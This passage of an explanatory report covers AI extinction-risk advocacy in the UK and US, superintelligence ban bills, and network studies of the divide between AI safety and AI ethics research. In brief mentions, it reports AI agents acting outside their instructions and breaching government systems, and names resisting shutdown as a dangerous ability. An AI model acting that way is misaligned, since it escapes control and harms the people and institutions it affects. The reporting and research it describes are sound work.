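The same figures suggest that informing politicians does not always persuade them. Of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it, 48.5% went on to sign. That is a high rate for strangers who made contact by email, but about half heard the information and did not sign. Politicians who accept such a meeting are also probably more receptive than those who ignore the email. A commenter on Alfour's post predicted that persuasion would matter more once the campaign moved from a vague statement to laws that cost companies a lot of money.

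### From signatures to a bill

ControlAI's demands have grown since February. The House of Lords had already held two debates in January. In the first, Lord Fairfax asked the government to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" and feared that only about five years remained (transcript, Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Hunt opened the second, on an international moratorium, by thanking ControlAI for its support. The minister who answered began with AI's potential for science, public services and growth.

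In March a group of MPs led by Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres in an AI emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, it might be the first legal definition of superintelligence if Parliament passed it. Kamal Ahmed (2026) reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* that by July Luciana Berger, a former MP now in the Lords, was leading a push with ControlAI to have AI formally recognised as such a threat.

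Sobel went further on 8 September and introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban superintelligence. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill covers systems able to seriously damage national security by displacing or getting around human authorities. Developers who broke the ban could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. Stan's (2026) *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* reports that three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill. The government declined, and bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without its help.

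A request for a ban goes well beyond the statement that 93 Westminster politicians had signed by May, so 70 names is a good result. Lake has also become harder to dismiss. In February the critic had found only one Facebook post about his meeting with ControlAI and doubted that AI was one of his main issues. In November Davies (2026) announced in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* that Lake would open the first debate on the subject in the main Commons chamber. MPs had previously discussed it in Westminster Hall, a secondary chamber. The opening speaker there in December 2025 thanked two members of PauseAI, which campaigns to pause AI development.

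ControlAI has also had some success abroad. One employee in Canada met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, which led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. According to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026), the witnesses included Miotti, Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Krueger and the head of MIRI. The hearings took the warning to a new audience, though many of the witnesses came from the same network as before.

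British supporters now usually present superintelligence as a threat to national security. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, wanted ministers to treat it as a security priority and to raise it when the UK chairs the G20 in 2027. The security argument gives ministers who find extinction far-fetched a familiar reason to act. It could also encourage countries to race to build superintelligence, though the UK is a poor place to test whether it does, since most of the leading AI companies are American.

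### How many researchers and how many advocates

Green-Lowe estimates that the United States has about 3.6 AI safety researchers for every advocate, which gives some support to Alfour's complaint about where talent goes. Charbel, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, would prefer a ratio of one to one, or even three advocates per researcher. Companies are already ignoring safety measures that researchers worked out years ago. In ratings that Charbel cites, the best company scored 35% for managing risk, and a company that adopted every good practice already in use in the industry would score 59%.

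Charbel also wants many more conversations because each one probably has little effect. In a well-known study of political persuasion, ten-minute talks on voters' doorsteps shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. A half-hour with a minister's chief of staff, who has twenty other priorities, is unlikely to do much better. Charbel thinks officials need to hear the same warning from several independent people, but funders tend to see the second and third organisation as redundant.

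But advocates need material from researchers. Charbel shows officials the same experiment on misaligned AI agents in every presentation. The critic who questioned ControlAI's numbers noticed that Lake's speech relied heavily on tests by Apollo Research, one of the technical organisations Alfour regards as a distraction. People also disagree about whether the known measures would be enough for future systems, particularly ones that keep learning after release. With 3.6 researchers for every advocate, the case for hiring more advocates is strong, but nobody has shown what the best ratio would be.

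### The dispute over a popular movement

Alex McCoy, who works on building left-wing support at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks neither experts nor briefings can beat the AI industry without allies. He told Transformer that Congress will pass something on AI regardless. He expects organised groups of voters to shape it, so AI safety advocates have to form such a group or join existing ones. He would start with jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, which he calls the "symptoms". The underlying problem, he says, is that a small group of investors and executives answer to nobody and want to concentrate enormous power in their companies. Left-wing organisers usually centre a campaign on the people a problem hurts most, and McCoy favours this for the practical reason that those people will fight the hardest.

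John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, agrees, although extinction is his own main concern. He worked in television and knew nothing about AI until he read an article by Yudkowsky in 2023. He imagines a family in Ohio where the father dislikes the AI rules at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, a teenager spends hours on ChatGPT, and an older daughter wants to leave college for construction work. They could all join a campaign without having heard of superintelligence. Sherman wants ordinary people to talk to their neighbours about AI, because the warnings now sound like a foreign language to those neighbours.

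Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, opposes building such a movement. He argues that it would have to take up everyone's complaints, turning AI safety into an "omnicause". Extinction would then be the easiest demand to drop when legislators bargained, because few members would have joined over it. A ban on new data centres might attract supporters without being good policy. Leicht considers expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation to be AI safety's best assets, and he fears a badly run movement would damage both. Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety, has a similar worry about facts, and gave the water use of data centres as a subject on which the two sides can hardly understand each other.

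McCoy and Sherman can reply that the extinction message had little appeal to begin with, since it came last in the American message test. Leicht's prediction is still plausible, because even Trippenbach and colleagues, who favour starting with everyday harms, admit that such a campaign might get no further than age limits for chatbots. Campaigners could make this less likely by choosing demands that would also reduce the risk of extinction, such as outside audits, over ones that would not, such as a cap on electricity prices.

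PauseAI's American branch tries to avoid the problem by deciding what to demand before seeking supporters. Felix de Simone, one of its organisers, says it welcomes people with any worry about AI, as long as they agree with its proposed solutions, including a pause. This condition keeps the demand from being diluted, but it gives someone whose main concern is electricity bills less reason to join. De Simone also wants to keep the cause bipartisan, having seen climate change become a party issue.

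### Protests and local campaigns

Protests specifically against superintelligence have been small. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that, a year earlier, no protest by the group had drawn even 50 people. The group has since helped organise a London protest that it calls the world's largest on AI, and 63 politicians have signed its open letter. Transformer estimated that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, joined Stop the AI Race's march on Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

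Opposition to data centres has already entered mainstream politics. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reports that Abigail Spanberger won the Virginia governorship in 2025 after promising to make data centres "pay their fair share" for electricity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills that year, some of which would have stopped the construction of new data centres altogether.

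This supports McCoy's view that people turn out for problems near home, but the comparison is imperfect. Residents can ask a local council to refuse planning permission, and thirty people at the right meeting may be enough to win. PauseAI wants an international agreement, which no council can provide, so it needs far more people before anyone has to respond. The residents may also have no objection to AI itself. Some would be happy for the company to build the data centre in the next county, where it could train the same model.

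A small protest can attract attention. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the San Francisco march, had earlier spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London because he thought one-day protests put no pressure on a company. Social Change Lab found that Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads, was unpopular but made home insulation a much bigger issue, which helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, prefers the example of the British campaign against slavery, which combined parliamentary allies with mass support. That campaign took twenty years to end the slave trade and about thirty more to end slavery, and many extinction-risk advocates don't expect to have that long.

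Violence is the most serious risk. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about extinction from AI and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer suggested that a well-organised movement might have given such anger a better outlet, and noted that decades of climate activism have led to few attacks on oil executives. Leicht could cite the same attack as a reason to stay away from mass politics. Careless language also strengthens his case. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted it.

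### Conservatives, churches and unions

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller took the warning to the American right. In September 2025 he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including members of Trump's administration. He called superintelligence a false god and said it would be disastrous for survival, education, work, marriage and religion. Miller had noticed that many people are oddly unconcerned about extinction, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived. He said husbands would no longer earn a living, young people would prefer AI partners, and AI tutors would teach children the values of the San Francisco Bay Area.

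Miller said that the audience asked good questions afterwards and that conservative media showed a good deal of interest, including an interview with a correspondent for Steve Bannon's *War Room*. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader was glad he had gone but thought it manipulative to speak as if he shared the audience's fear of atheism when he might not. Miller replied that he is now agnostic and believes atheists in AI safety have been too dismissive of religion.

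Miller's language could also alienate people outside the room. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate, and urged the audience to treat developers as traitors. The comparison to immigrants may have worked on that audience, but it would disgust many AI ethics researchers, some of whom campaign against automated surveillance of migrants. Advocates who talk to several communities have to assume that each will hear what they tell the others.

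Religious leaders have been more willing to speak about AI than to campaign on extinction. Besides the evangelical letter to Trump, Transformer reported in December 2025 that advocates had put their hopes in Pope Leo XIV. The pope had described AI as a challenge to human dignity, justice and labour, concerns that overlap with AI ethics at least as much as with AI safety. The appeals have produced statements so far, but it will matter more whether priests and pastors repeat them to their congregations.

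Unions took up AI for their own reasons. In 2023 Hollywood's writers and actors went on strike partly for protection against AI-written scripts and digital copies of performers, and both won contract terms on AI. Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* also describes the Google employees whose protests made the company leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone warfare. Those employees could withhold labour the company needed, which protesters outside an AI company cannot do. Extinction-risk advocates would gain a great deal from such allies, but a union can settle once its members have a good contract, and a contract for screenwriters does not slow the development of superintelligence.

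### The American bill and the midterms

Bernie Sanders has brought the popular and extinction-focused approaches closest together. He has spent his career attacking billionaires, and in February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. On 23 September he presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Greg Casar of Texas is the co-sponsor.

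In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar propose pausing advanced AI development until a new federal department has rules and a system for reviewing models. The department would watch for dangerous abilities, such as resisting shutdown, and supervise their removal. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

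Their definition of superintelligence is much broader than the usual one, and includes any system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks or that someone could easily modify to do so. The magazine Reason objected that this would criminalise AI systems already in use. Sobel's bill is narrower because it depends on whether a system can get around human authorities. The American bill has not become law. According to Reason, in November Casar named a smaller measure, a ban on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

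The November midterm elections made some kind of AI law more likely. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI executives and investors, said it had raised $140 million to support candidates friendly to the industry. Its targets included Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem* describes how he campaigned partly on standing up to the network's donors. Bores lost his primary, though a commenter on Charbel's essay noted that the margin was four points, after forecasts of ten or more.

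Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), Transformer judged that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It considered strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although Trump would still have to sign it. But AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Candidates had talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, so the new members of Congress have a clearer mandate on those issues than on extinction. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht had advised preparing for the period just after the midterms, because the next primaries would soon make compromise difficult again.

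### How much the advocates caused

ControlAI's influence is easiest to see in Parliament. It wrote the bill that Sobel introduced and helped draft the shutdown amendment, and Lord Hunt thanked it in the chamber. Without its staff, those texts would not exist, and some of the debates probably would not have happened. It is much harder to say whether ControlAI changed what MPs believe or only gave those who already distrusted AI companies something to sign.

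Events also helped persuade politicians. By September several companies had disclosed that their AI agents had acted outside their instructions, and Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) linked the American bill to concerns about such agents. Davies' article on Lake's debate mentions agents that had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. The number of ControlAI's British supporters rose only from 112 to 125 between February and May, before the summer's worst news. The September letter then gathered more than 70 names for a ban. That timing suggests the incidents helped a great deal, though the earlier briefings may have determined how legislators understood them. An MP who already knew why researchers worry about AI systems escaping control would more easily have seen an escaped agent as a warning.

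Sanders was hostile to technology billionaires long before he visited MIRI, and he might have proposed some tough AI law anyway. But a ban aimed at systems that could disempower humanity is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have been asking for, so they may have influenced what he proposed more than his decision to act.

The midterm results are the weakest evidence of the campaign groups' influence. These groups choose whom to support, and one that backs likely winners will have a good record even if its money changes nothing. A large swing to one party also helps many of its candidates win. Crediting the pro-safety groups would require showing that their candidates did better than similar candidates without their help.

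ControlAI could measure its own effect more easily. It cannot brief every MP at once, so it could choose at random which MPs to approach first, then compare what they and the remaining MPs say and sign over the following months. MPs talk to each other, which would make any difference harder to detect, and many would refuse a meeting. Even so, funders would learn more about direct briefing from this comparison than from a longer list of supporters.

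## How far apart the two research communities are

The distance between AI safety and AI ethics depends on how one measures it. Roytburg and Miller mapped who writes papers with whom and found that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at whether papers in each field discuss the other field, and classed 95.4% of them as disengaged. The gap is real, but both numbers depend a good deal on how the researchers labelled people and papers.

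### Measuring distance in a small network

Suppose that eight people study AI. Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev work on AI safety, and Esi, Farah, Gus and Hana work on AI ethics. A tie joins any two people who have written a paper together. There are ten ties:

| Where the tie falls | Co-authors |
|---|---|
| Within AI safety | Ana–Ben, Ana–Chloe, Ben–Chloe, Chloe–Dev |
| Within AI ethics | Esi–Farah, Esi–Gus, Farah–Gus, Gus–Hana |
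| Between the fields | Dev–Esi, Dev–Farah |

Homophily is the share of ties that join members of the same group. Eight of the ten ties do, so homophily is 80%. If people formed ties at random, ignoring the division between the fields, homophily would still be about 43%, because 12 of the 28 possible pairs among the eight people are within a field.

Homophily can also be calculated for each group. Four of the six ties involving a safety author are within safety, so its homophily is 67%. The figure for ethics is the same. Both are lower than the overall 80% because Dev's two ties to ethics authors are included in the totals for both groups, but each is counted only once in the overall total.

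The shortest path between two people is the one with the fewest ties, or steps. Ana's shortest path to Hana takes five steps, through Chloe, Dev, Esi and Gus. On average, two people in the same field are 1.3 steps apart, and two people in different fields are 3 steps apart. Everyone can reach all the members of their own field within two steps, but only five of the 16 cross-field pairs are that close.

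A broker is a person who lies on many of the shortest paths between two groups. Dev is the only safety author who has written with anyone in ethics, so every path between another safety author and an ethics author passes through Dev. This makes Dev the broker for all 12 of those pairs, and the fields would have no connection if Dev left.

Dev might be a broker for reasons unrelated to the two fields, though. To check, researchers can keep the ties and reassign the field labels at random. Suppose Ana, Chloe, Esi and Gus now count as safety authors and the other four as ethics authors. Dev still links six of the 12 cross-field pairs that do not include Dev, because Dev is in the middle of the network. Researchers repeat this shuffling many times and compare the average with the real figure. Only the difference can be related to the division between the fields.

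### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover natural language processing, and three have narrower subjects, including FAccT and AIES. The 2025 papers from two of the largest, NeurIPS and ICML, were not yet in the archives.

Roytburg and Miller searched the papers for 114 keywords from AI safety, such as "reward hacking" and "distributional shift", and 102 from AI ethics, such as "racial bias" and "facial recognition". In a test on 225 papers whose subject they already knew, the keywords matched 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but also many irrelevant ones. They therefore used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify whether each matching paper was mainly about either field, which left 6,442 papers. Two people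 checked 120 of the model's classifications, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

Roytburg and Miller classed a paper as pure safety if all its keywords came from the safety list (2,874 papers) and as pure ethics if they all came from the ethics list (2,959). They classed the other 609 as mixed, then labelled authors by combining the scores of their papers. They dropped everyone with only one paper in the collection, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. This cut the number of authors from 20,690 to 4,564.

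People in both fields write mostly with their own colleagues. In this network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field (homophily), compared with about 50% if ties between two groups of similar size were random. In *Closing the Gap*, the blogger bradleclerc compares this with a study of Brazilian science, in which 64.8% of collaborations stayed within one discipline, but acknowledges that a whole country's disciplines are not directly comparable to two small communities that both study AI. Those communities might be expected to mix more than physicists and historians do.

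Homophily was 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, both lower than the overall figure for the same reason as in the network of eight. To produce all three percentages, there must have been about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 between the fields.

Roytburg and Miller also drew a network of papers, with a link between any two papers that share an author. Its homophily was lower, at 71.2%. Of the links that involved a safety paper, only 46.5% led to another safety paper, and the rest led to ethics papers. The figure would be about a third by chance, so safety papers cluster, but many have an author who has also written an ethics paper. If one person writes a paper with a safety group and another with an ethics group, the two papers are linked even if the groups have never met.

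The shortest paths show a smaller gap. Within five steps, 16.9% of cross-field pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels. The full figures also include pairs within each field:

| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

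Within three steps, ethics authors were more likely to reach each other than to reach safety authors. Within five steps, they were more likely to reach safety authors. AI ethics is itself scattered, so the idea of two dense camps fits safety better than ethics. Within seven steps, authors in different fields were only one percentage point less likely to reach each other than the average for pairs within a field, and that difference could be due to chance.

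Roytburg and Miller also tried a measure that treats frequent co-authors as closer, so that two people with four joint papers are a quarter as far apart as two people with one. Pairs of researchers from different fields again tended to be farther apart, but the average distances were similar.

Separate conferences may explain part of the gap between AI safety and AI ethics, but not all of it, because the two fields often use the same ones. In *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI research deals with racism against Black people, Silva and Oduro (2026) classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They found that 65.8% of the ethics papers appeared at general conferences on machine learning or language, where safety researchers publish nearly all their conference papers. But only 63 of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences. Ethics researchers can therefore meet safety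 researchers at general conferences such as NeurIPS, but safety researchers who never go to ethics conferences such as FAccT will miss much of AI ethics, especially the non-technical work.

The number of safety papers in Silva and Oduro's collection rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, more than half of the six-year total. Roytburg and Miller leave out authors with a single paper, so their network is missing many newcomers to safety research. They also give one homophily figure for the whole period, which can't show whether the gap between the two communities is growing or shrinking.

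### The mixed majority

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 51% were mixed, 27% were pure safety and 22% were pure ethics. This seems to support Bristow and colleagues' argument that the two stereotypes overlap and leave many people out.

But it takes very little to count as mixed. The keyword lists put "explainability" under safety and "AI in healthcare" under ethics, so a single paper on explaining an AI's diagnosis to a doctor could make all its authors mixed. Someone who has written ten papers about reward hacking and one about data privacy also counts as mixed. People who write more papers are more likely to be counted this way, and among authors with only one paper, about 9% were mixed. The 51% is therefore weak evidence of how many people work in both communities, and some mixed authors may not think of themselves as belonging to either.

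There is also a problem with how the network treats mixed authors. A pure safety author has written only safety papers, and a pure ethics author only ethics papers. The two can't have written a paper together, because it would have made at least one of them mixed. Yet about one in six of the ties that Roytburg and Miller counted joins a safety author to an ethics author, so those ties must involve people they had labelled mixed. They probably assigned each mixed author to the field that supplied most of that person's keywords, which would split a large and varied middle group into two camps. Their code is public, so other researchers can check.

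Labelling people by their joint papers also inflates homophily. If Dev and Esi write a paper about reward hacking, they gain a tie, and the paper moves both their labels towards safety. Co-authors will therefore tend to have similar labels even if neither cares which field the other belongs to. Shuffling the labels does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between people's labels and their papers. A fairer test would label each co-author in a pair using only papers the two did not write together. Homophily would probably fall by an unknown amount.

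Long author lists could distort the figure further. A paper with 30 authors creates 435 ties, and if it is a typical safety paper, most of them will link two safety researchers. *What holds AI safety together?* gives each tie less weight as the author list gets longer. Roytburg and Miller weight ties only by how many papers two people have written together.

The gap still appears in the network of papers, where homophily is 71.2%, well above chance. This network does not have the same circularity, because the papers had their labels before Roytburg and Miller linked them.

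### Whether a few people hold the fields together

Roytburg and Miller claim that the connection between the fields is fragile and depends on very few people. According to their abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections. The matching figure in their results table, 88.1%, is the share of cross-field shortest paths that pass through the top 5% of authors. They give no such result for papers, so "papers" in the abstract is almost certainly a mistake for "authors". The word also appears in the version they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

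The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, carried 58.0% of the cross-field paths. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 1% still carried 52.9%. Like Dev, these people are in the middle of the whole network and would connect almost any two groups of AI researchers. Only about five percentage points of their share relates to the division between safety and ethics.

AI safety also depends on a few brokers to connect its own researchers. *What holds AI safety together?* found that fewer than 10% of authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who most often lay on the shortest path between two others. Most of them had moved between universities and industry mid-career.

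Roytburg and Miller also rewired the co-authorship ties at random, keeping each author's number of co-authors the same. The top 1% then carried only 38.3% of the paths. So AI research relies on a few people more than a random network would, but this would be true even if nobody had distinguished safety from ethics.

To test for fragility, they removed the authors with the most co-authors and recalculated the shares. After they had removed 100, the share of paths that the top 1% carried was zero. bradleclerc took this to mean that the fields were "completely disconnected". But the share was also zero with shuffled labels and in the rewired network. The likeliest reason is that the 100 authors included all of the top 1%, and people who are no longer in a network cannot carry any of its paths. The fields must still have been connected, because the top 5% carried most of the paths that remained:

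| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

Roytburg and Miller write that connectivity fell far faster in the real network than in the comparisons, but this was not true for the top 5%. Over 200 removals, their share fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, compared with 39 when labels were shuffled and 59 when ties were rewired.

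Their homophily figures are better evidence of fragility. Removing the 200 authors with the most co-authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 89.7%, so the share of ties between the fields fell from 16.9% to 10.3%. Well-connected people clearly have more than their share of cross-field ties, and the fields would be further apart without them. But 200 people are more than 4% of the network, and they are unlikely to all leave at once. The original abstract included a warning, omitted from the IASEAI version, that removing even a small number of authors or papers dramatically increases segregation.

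### How papers deal with the other field

Two people can read and answer each other's work for years without writing a paper together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study, published in March 2026 and revised in October, comes closer to measuring this kind of exchange. They collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read each one and score it from 1 to 4 on two scales. They had no full text for 19 papers, so their results cover the other 3,536.

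The engagement scale measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, or the tensions between the two. A paper scores 1 if it never addresses the other field as a field, 2 if it mentions it in passing, 3 if the discussion is a major thread and 4 if it is the main topic. The integration scale measures how far a paper brings the concerns of both fields together in one argument. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treated scores of 3 and 4 as high, which gave them four modes:

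| Mode | Engagement | Integration | AI ethics papers | AI safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

A coexisting paper covers the other field's concerns without discussing that field's views on them. For instance, a safety paper might list discrimination among a model's risks but never mention ethics researchers' debates about how to measure it. A bridging paper discusses the other field's arguments and uses them. A confrontational paper also discusses them but rejects how the other field frames the problem.

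AI ethics papers were more than four times as likely as AI safety papers to be confrontational toward the other field. Some ethics researchers argue, for example, that fears of losing control of AI assume AI works better than deployed systems often do. AI safety papers were about twice as likely as ethics papers to coexist with the other field or try to bridge the two. When safety researchers engage with AI ethics, they tend to borrow its ideas, often without discussing where those ideas came from.

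The larger number of confrontational ethics papers, 26 compared with six in safety, does not make ethics researchers the more hostile side. A safety researcher who thinks bias is unimportant can leave it out, and the paper will count as disengaged, but an ethics researcher who objects to being ignored has to mention AI safety, and that paper may count as confrontational. Open confrontation was very rare in both fields, so very little of the quarrel over the 2023 letters has reached the research literature.

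The language model's scores were only moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh themselves scored 272 papers, made up of all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 random ones that it had classed as disengaged. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing. That raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the higher figures partly reflect the model's influence on the human scores.

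A sample of 100 is also small compared with the more than 3,300 disengaged papers. If the model was wrong about one in a hundred of them, it missed about 34 papers, more than the whole confrontational group. The exact counts for the rare modes are therefore uncertain, but only a far larger error would make any of them common.

### Whether silence means disengagement

Most AI papers are as specialised as a heart surgeon's paper on stents. Such a paper will not discuss cancer research, but that doesn't mean the surgeon is ignoring oncologists. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh drew part of their safety collection from a list of 35 labs that includes OpenAI, Google Research and Meta, which also do a great deal of ordinary machine learning. One of the safety papers they cite is *Normalization and Effective Learning Rates in Reinforcement Learning*, and a paper on that subject would have little reason to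 discuss the priorities of AI ethics.

Their scoring rules broaden the definition of disengagement further. Using the other field's methods or topics does not count as engagement, so an ethics paper about training a model on human ratings, a standard technique in alignment, scores 1 unless it also discusses what safety researchers think. A passing mention scores only 2. Although 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referred to the other field, most of these, amounting to more than a quarter of all the papers, still counted as disengaged.

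The 95.4% is hard to interpret because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't compare it with the figure for any other pair of fields. Papers on computer vision may discuss robotics as a field just as rarely, in which case 95.4% is normal for technical research. The researchers could also have looked separately at papers that ought to discuss both fields, such as broad surveys of AI risk or proposals for AI laws. If 95% of those were disengaged, specialisation would be a much less plausible explanation.

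Silva and Oduro provide some evidence that specialisation doesn't fully explain the silence between the two fields. Only 8.8% of the safety papers used any AI ethics vocabulary. Just 11.3% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 77.8% of the ethics papers. The fields also rely on different evidence. Almost all safety papers (93.8%) used automated metrics. About 1% used data from human participants, compared with almost 10% of ethics papers.

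Some of this contrast comes from the definitions, as Silva and Oduro partly acknowledge. Most papers on social bias in language models counted as ethics, whoever wrote them. The measure of harm to people also excluded papers that mentioned only catastrophic risk, so a paper about preventing human extinction could count as not mentioning harm to people. Even so, few safety papers on harmful outputs included even a sentence about who gets hurt, though they easily could have.

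Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the wording of safety and ethics papers has become more similar over the years, which is one sign that the fields are moving closer. Most of the change came from safety papers becoming more like ethics papers. But the two researchers warn that AI writing tools, now used in both fields, may be making all scientific prose sound alike. They also identify research problems that the fields already share, so there is a good deal of overlap even between people who never mention each other.

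### What the papers leave out

Many of the people in the public dispute hardly appear in these studies. Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's study, only 28 were mainly about scheming and deception, controlling untrustworthy AI, tests for dangerous abilities, or biological risk. The rest were largely about how models work internally, how to attack them, and how to train them to behave. Extinction-risk advocates are even rarer at these conferences, since groups such as ControlAI and PauseAI write for legislators and the public.

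Roytburg and Miller used only conference proceedings, so they also missed the researchers who told Krueger that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Those researchers are probably further from AI ethics than anyone in the network. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reached more of this group by including MIRI and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, but they acknowledge that their collection may miss what happens on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and social media. A researcher who publishes only technical papers can still attack the other field online, so hostility could be much more common than it appears from 32 papers.

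Counting policy work, by contrast, could make the two communities look closer. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice wrote a joint letter in October 2023, but this created no tie in a co-authorship network. Two people can give evidence at the same hearing, advise the same senator or draft the same rules on outside audits without writing a paper together. Some of the closest working relationships between AI safety and AI ethics may have formed this way, and neither study would have found them.

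## Why AI safety and AI ethics researchers distrust each other

Researchers in the two fields rarely attack each other in papers, but many have firm views about the other community's mistakes and motives. Critics in AI ethics believe that warnings of extinction divert help from people whom AI is already hurting and benefit the companies building it. Some also trace the warnings to an ugly intellectual tradition, or think there is too little evidence for them. People in AI safety complain that AI ethics researchers underestimate how fast AI is improving, propose remedies that engineers can't build, and give too little weight to the size of a possible catastrophe.

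### The distraction argument

The distraction argument is the claim that attention to extinction risk takes attention, money or laws away from present-day harms. In 2023 the journal Nature made it in an editorial, which called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and "not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*, a later reply. Gebru went further that June, calling the warnings a diversion by people who had themselves invested heavily in AI companies. Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

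1. Attention, money and lawmakers' time are limited.
2. Warnings of extinction use up some of them.
3. Part of what the warnings use up would otherwise have gone to present-day harms.
4. Therefore, people whom AI already harms get less help than they would have.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers disagree about where the resources used for warnings of AI extinction would otherwise have gone. Few people would dispute that resources are limited or that the warnings use some of them.

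Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, give a different version of the argument, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer those discussions towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. They find little evidence that it does any of this. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Their version is easier to refute than it should be, because extinction warnings could take up a committee's time without causing an investment boom. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the answer.

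Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Other groups read about present-day harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Depending on the experiment, participants then judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

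Headlines about AI catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines had no consistent effect on views of present-day harms. In the first experiment, people who read them also thought AI was slightly more capable of causing present-day harms, the opposite of what we would expect if the headlines had distracted them. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present-day harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale.

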